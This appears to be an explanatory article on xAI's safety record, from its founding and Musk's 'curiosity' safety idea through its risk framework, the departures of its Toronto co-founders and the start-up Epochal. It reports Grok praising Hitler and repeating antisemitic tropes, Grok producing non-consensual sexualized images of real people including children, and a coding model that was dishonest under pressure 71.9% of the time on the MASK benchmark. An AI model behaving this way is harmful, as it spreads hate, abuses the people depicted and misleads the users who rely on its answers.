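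The team worked fast. It finished training Grok-0, a prototype with 33 billion parameters, on August 18, five weeks after the launch. But it took sixteen weeks to show anything to the public, longer than the "couple of weeks" the team member had hoped for. Within five weeks of opening early access to Grok in November, xAI released a tool for writing prompts, an interface for developers and a version of Grok for paying users of X (formerly Twitter). The company described the first release as the best it could do with two months of training.

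xAI was still small in November 2023, when Beltran could name only two technical staff besides the founders, one from Tesla and one from Meta. It then recruited heavily from Google. The Information's *Elon Musk’s xAI Runs on Ex-Google Talent* (2025) counted at least 40 former Google employees hired since 2023, at least 19 of them in 2025. That suggests xAI had hired about twenty by the end of 2024, so any habits the Toronto founders brought would have had to compete with Google's.

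### Musk's account of safety

The idea most closely associated with xAI's early approach to safety came from Musk. In April 2023 he had talked about building "TruthGPT", a maximally truth-seeking AI, as Sriram, Mehta and colleagues (2023) reported for Reuters. At xAI's launch he argued that the safest AI would be as curious and truth-seeking as possible, because such a superintelligence would find a universe with humanity in it more interesting than one without. He distrusted programming a morality into an AI because he thought someone could invert it.

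In his blog essay *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, Scott Alexander disputed Musk's plan to make curiosity an AI's overriding motive. One problem is that being interested in something is different from caring what happens to it. Biologists, for example, can find fruit flies very interesting without caring about their welfare. Musk also offered no method for making curiosity the overriding motive.

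Musk's argument relies on the AI choosing to keep humanity around, which is hard to reconcile with Zhang's earlier statement to Goldberg that he wanted AI to stay under human control. Musk and Zhang agreed about regulation, at least in broad terms. Musk wanted a referee for the industry and would accept some delay for safety. Kosic, by contrast, told listeners that the biggest danger was a monopoly by a couple of companies. McBride and Metz (2023) also attributed this remark to him in *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*.

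One speaker offered a more technical view, saying that aerospace engineers probably could not build a safe rocket without understanding how it works, and that xAI would take the same approach to AI. No other source identifies the speaker, although the remark is consistent with Zhang's statement in his introduction that he wanted to understand how models behave. The summary that xAI posted afterwards, reproduced in a forum thread called *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, covers Musk's argument about curiosity but omits the rocket comparison and the plan to start from checkable mathematics.

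xAI's only named adviser was Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. He took a token salary of $1 and no financial stake, and he was still advising the company in November 2024, when he also became an adviser to the data-labelling company Scale AI, according to Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*. Hendrycks had done research on robustness himself, and he was the lead author of the MATH benchmark on which xAI tested Grok. He is therefore another plausible source for the safety items in the November agenda, although there is no public account of what he advised.

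Wu had his own link to the Center. Time reported that the Center published a statement in May 2023 warning of the risk of human extinction from AI. Wu signed it, apparently the only founder to do so.

xAI announced that Grok had a "rebellious streak" and would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. Fortune's *xAI’s ‘rebellious’ Grok chatbot may amuse Elon Musk and his fans* (2023) called this a weird way to try to achieve AI safety. In the same announcement, xAI promised to work towards safeguards against catastrophic misuse but did not describe any.

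xAI made more specific promises in May 2024, when it joined other developers in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to Fortune (2025), the signatories pledged to disclose their models' capabilities and inappropriate uses, and to be open about how they assessed risks and what they found.

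## What happened to the Toronto founders and the safety work they were responsible for?

By the summer of 2025, Ba was, at least formally, in charge of safety at xAI. He headed research, safety and enterprise, oversaw a large portion of the company and reported directly to Musk, according to Business Insider reporting cited by The Varsity. Wu ran foundation models and reasoning and also reported to Musk, according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026). Zhang ran xAI's image-generation product and had some responsibility for its coding tools.

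Musk promoted Wu and Zhang during 2025, and by November The Information counted them as two of the most important figures at the company. Business Insider reported that most of Ba's duties, including safety, had passed to them by the new year. The date of the handover is not public, and outsiders may not have noticed it, since *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) still described Ba in February as the co-founder who led research and safety. It is also unclear how Wu and Zhang divided the safety work.

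| Founder | Areas he ran | Safety duties | Announced his exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ba | Research and enterprise | Head of safety in summer 2025; had handed over most duties by the new year | February 10, 2026 |
| Wu | Foundation models and reasoning | Took over some of Ba's duties by the new year | February 9, 2026 |
| Zhang | Image generation; coding for at least part of the time | Took over some of Ba's duties by the new year | March 12, 2026 |

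These titles show whom the company held responsible, but not who made a given decision. Musk seems to have made the decision in the first big incident.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had significantly improved Grok. According to The Varsity, he had updated the system to make the chatbot more "politically incorrect". Over the next few days, Grok praised Hitler, made violent sexual threats and, according to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), repeated a neo-Nazi trope about Jews more than 100 times in an hour. The letter, addressed to Musk, described a pattern. In May, Grok had already expressed doubt that six million Jews died in the Holocaust.

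On July 8 the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". Later that week Ba appeared on the livestream that introduced Grok 4 and said that Grok 2 had been only a concept a year earlier. Fortune (2025) took the MechaHitler episode as evidence that Musk had put speed ahead of safety. Ba was head of safety at the time, but there is no public account of whether he reviewed the update, objected to it or knew about it in advance.

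xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, as Fortune reported a week later, although it had promised in Seoul the year before to be open about its risk assessments. xAI was not the only company with weak safety plans. The same article cited an index by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, which found that all the major developers lacked robust ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic had at least become more transparent.

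### The risk management framework

xAI did have a safety policy in draft. In xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), dated February 10, the company promised an updated version within three months and applied the draft only to models it had not yet begun to develop. The final *Risk Management Framework* took six months. xAI (2025) published it on August 20, while Ba was still in charge of safety.

It deals with two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control, and is most specific about biological and chemical weapons. xAI identified five steps a person would have to complete to build such a weapon: planning, getting around supply controls, acquiring materials, understanding the theory and carrying out the laboratory methods. Filters check users' conversations for these topics and make Grok decline to answer. To be released, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on a test xAI built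 with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

xAI's other protections are less extensive. For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, xAI relied on training its models to refuse clearly criminal requests, because outside testers had found the models less capable than a human professional. It judged that its models did not substantially raise the risk from nuclear or radiological weapons.

xAI's only numerical limit for loss of control is on dishonesty. The company committed to releasing only models that were dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers when asked neutrally with its answers under pressure to lie. That limit is very loose, and dishonesty under pressure is at best a partial measure of whether people could lose control of a system.

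xAI broke the limit almost immediately. About a week after publishing the framework it released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, pointed this out and quoted the company's reasons. xAI argued that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. But programming agents run commands on real computers, so it is hard to see why honesty would matter less for them.

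Much of the rest of the framework is optional. In an emergency xAI "may" notify the police, cut off users or shut a system down, and it "may" publish its test results. The framework also allows xAI to release a model when the expected benefits outweigh the risks that a benchmark reveals. xAI made firmer promises to assign "risk owners" to deal with particular risks and to let employees report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. It didn't name the risk owners, so the document doesn't show what Ba, Wu or Zhang were responsible for.

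Very little of the framework resembles the founders' Toronto research. It doesn't include formal verification or a model trained to check another model's arguments, and resistance to adversarial attacks is the only safety item from xAI's 2023 agenda that clearly reappears. Dan Hendrycks, the company's adviser, is a more visible influence. He co-wrote MASK and a benchmark for knowledge useful in making weapons of mass destruction, and xAI adopted both.

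On December 31, xAI (2025) issued a successor written to comply with California's new frontier AI law. The version xAI (2026) dated June 30, after all three founders had left, adds the risk that people could use highly manipulative models to cause large-scale harm.

### The sexualized images

None of the August framework's numerical limits applied to hate speech or sexual images, but the framework described xAI's monitoring of Grok on X as a way to spot problems and respond rapidly. Around the new year, a Grok feature let users turn pictures of real people, including children, into sexualized images without those people's consent. The monitoring either failed or did not lead to quick action. *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?*, a February TechCrunch article, put the number of sexualized images at more than a million.

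According to The Decoder, xAI allowed this for weeks and backed down only under pressure from the authorities. The company later said it had updated the chatbot to block such images, Nolan reported. Authorities in several countries opened criminal investigations.

If Business Insider's dates are right, Wu and Zhang had most of the safety duties by then. Zhang was probably the founder with the most direct formal responsibility, since he also oversaw image generation. This does not show that he chose to release the feature without adequate safeguards, or that he had the authority to withdraw it himself.

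### Who made the decisions?

Two former employees blamed Musk. One told The Verge, in *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, that safety was "a dead org". The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever" in the image model or the chatbot, and that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he equated safety with censorship. Futurism's *Safety Last* and other outlets repeated these remarks, but all of the remarks come from the same two anonymous people. "Zero safety" is also an exaggeration if the weapons filters worked as xAI described them. Still, the claim about Musk's attitude fits the July update and his longstanding complaints about censorship.

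Musk replied on X that "everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news. He argued that Tesla and SpaceX make the safest cars and rockets without a large separate safety department, and that such departments often exist to reassure outsiders. His argument fits poorly with xAI's own framework, which contrasts AI with aerospace engineering because nobody can anticipate all the ways the public might use a model.

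The most detailed public accusation is against Ba. Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and worked on post-training (the stage that shapes how a trained model behaves), sued the company in California in June 2026. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported his claim that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present to its leaders on safety. He says he had repeatedly complained that the company was neglecting safety. If his account is correct, the firing came within weeks of xAI's written promise to protect employees who raised concerns.

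Kim's lawyers blame Ba, not Musk, for the alleged retaliation. They claim that Musk told Ba to follow the law and set up safety processes, but that Ba ignored him and pushed Kim out, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns*. They also claim that Ba tried to avoid safety testing required in the EU for "Grok Code 1", apparently the same programming model that had exceeded the dishonesty limit.

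These are allegations from one side of a lawsuit. Kim has since become president of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, The American Bazaar reported, so he knows the subject well, but he is not neutral about his own dismissal. His account does not necessarily contradict the anonymous ones. Musk could have wanted a less restricted chatbot and still expected his staff to carry out the tests the law required. In that case, Ba would have had real power over testing and much less over what Grok was allowed to say. There is too little public evidence to establish this, but such a division would explain why some former colleagues blame Musk and another blames Ba.

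### The departures

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in early February 2026. Musk presented the merger as a step towards data centres in orbit. Nolan noted the more practical motive of raising the enormous amounts of capital xAI needed for chips and electricity. He also reported that Musk hoped to take the combined company public as early as June. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *xAI Co-Founder Tony Yuhuai Wu Reportedly Buys ₹670 Crore California Mansion* (2026).

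Wu announced his departure within days, on the night of February 9, and Ba followed on February 10. Both announcements were friendly. Wu wrote that it was time for his next chapter and that a small team "armed with AIs can move mountains", as quoted in Business Chief's *Elon Musk's xAI*. Ba thanked Musk, said he was proud of the team and promised to stay close as a friend.

The next day Musk wrote that he had reorganised xAI to make it faster, which had "required parting ways with some people". Finviz's *Elon Musk Addresses xAI Exodus, Announces Reorganization* (2026) noted that he did not say who they were or whether anyone had left by choice. In *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover*, Wayt linked the two exits to Musk's dissatisfaction with xAI's progress. The Decoder wrote that the scandal over the images probably had nothing to do with Wu's decision.

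According to The Varsity, Zhang took over responsibilities from Ba and Wu, and in the new structure he ran Imagine, the image and video division. A month later he announced that he had left. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) dates the announcement to March 12, while The Varsity dates it to March 13. The Financial Times reported that Musk had blamed him for problems with the coding product and relieved him of his main duties. This is a little puzzling, because Analytics Insight's *Elon Musk Restructures xAI After Co-Founders Exit* reported that the February reorganisation had put Kroiss in charge of coding. Perhaps Musk was blaming Zhang for earlier work, or responsibilities had changed again.

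On the day Zhang announced his exit, Musk posted that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations up. In February he had told staff that some people are better suited to the early stages of a company, Fortune (2026) reported. Macrohard, xAI's project to build an agent that could do any office job, had reportedly stalled after Pohlen left within weeks of being appointed to lead it.

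The Varsity wrote that all three Toronto founders had been "dramatically ousted", and that Musk reportedly blamed them, among others, for Grok's lacklustre performance. The evidence that Zhang was ousted is fairly good, because he lost his main duties before he left, which in effect pushed him out. The evidence is weaker for Ba and Wu, since Musk never publicly said he had dismissed either of them. Their polite farewells prove little, because departing executives rarely criticise a company in which they may still hold shares. Ba had apparently lost most of his duties before he left, while Wu had recently gained some, so they may well have left for different reasons.

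xAI's automated reply to The Varsity's questions was "Legacy Media Lies." By the end of March, all eleven of the people who had founded xAI with Musk had left.

### What they did next

Ba wrote in his farewell post that he was going back to thinking about "the big picture". Business Today's *Elon Musk's xAI sees co-founder exit, Jimmy Ba bids farewell* (2026) reported that he expected 2026 to be an exceptionally consequential year. He predicted that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, would probably begin within twelve months. Many safety researchers consider this one of the most dangerous developments in AI, because systems could become more capable faster than people can learn to control them. Ba presented it as a reason for excitement and proposed no precautions. The Varsity reported that he was still a professor at Toronto in March, but little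 public information is available about his work since then.

Even less has been published about what Wu did after leaving xAI. In August 2026 the Free Press Journal recounted his career and departure but named no new employer or company. In his published farewell, he hinted at a small start-up. He had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, but he wrote about opportunity in the farewell.

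Zhang has been much more visible. On November 24, 2026, he and two xAI co-founders from outside the Toronto group, Dai and Kroiss, launched Epochal, a company that aims to build AI that can forecast events. Zhang put in $100 million of his own money, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* (Constantin, 2026).

Epochal's first product, Time Portal, is used to train AI to forecast. Waiting for real events is slow, but an AI practising on past events can look up what happened. Time Portal addresses this by letting the AI browse the web as it stood at a chosen moment in the past 30 years. Searches return only pages that existed by then, and each page opens as an old snapshot. The AI works on a simulated computer whose clock, software and downloads match the same date. The developer then compares the AI's forecast with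 what happened.

With enough past questions, a developer can measure how good the forecasts are. One common score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The developer could then reward the model during training for improving its score over thousands of questions, without waiting months for each answer.

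The archive holds more than a trillion pages, and the team built the system in 90 days, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *xAI联创张国栋戴自航创业，90天搓出互联网时光机* (2026). Zhang called it a warm-up project.

Epochal tested it by having agents forecast 347 open questions from the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, then replaying the same questions through Time Portal a few weeks later. The two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.98. If the archive had leaked the answers, the replayed forecasts should have moved towards the true outcomes, so this is good evidence that it didn't leak much. The correlation doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate, because an agent that was wrong in the same way both times would also produce a high correlation.

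The test also covered only a few weeks. A model trained on the web up to 2026 may be able to name the winner of the 2008 American election even if the archive hides every page about it. To use the older parts of the archive fairly, a developer would need a model with an earlier training cutoff, or questions too obscure for the model to have learnt the answers.

Constantin reported that Epochal has not said how it gathered the pages or whether it has licences for them. The launch coverage does not connect the project with the prover-verifier game, and the two are only slightly similar. Both check an AI's answers, but Time Portal compares them with recorded events, while the game uses a second network that has to learn which arguments to trust.
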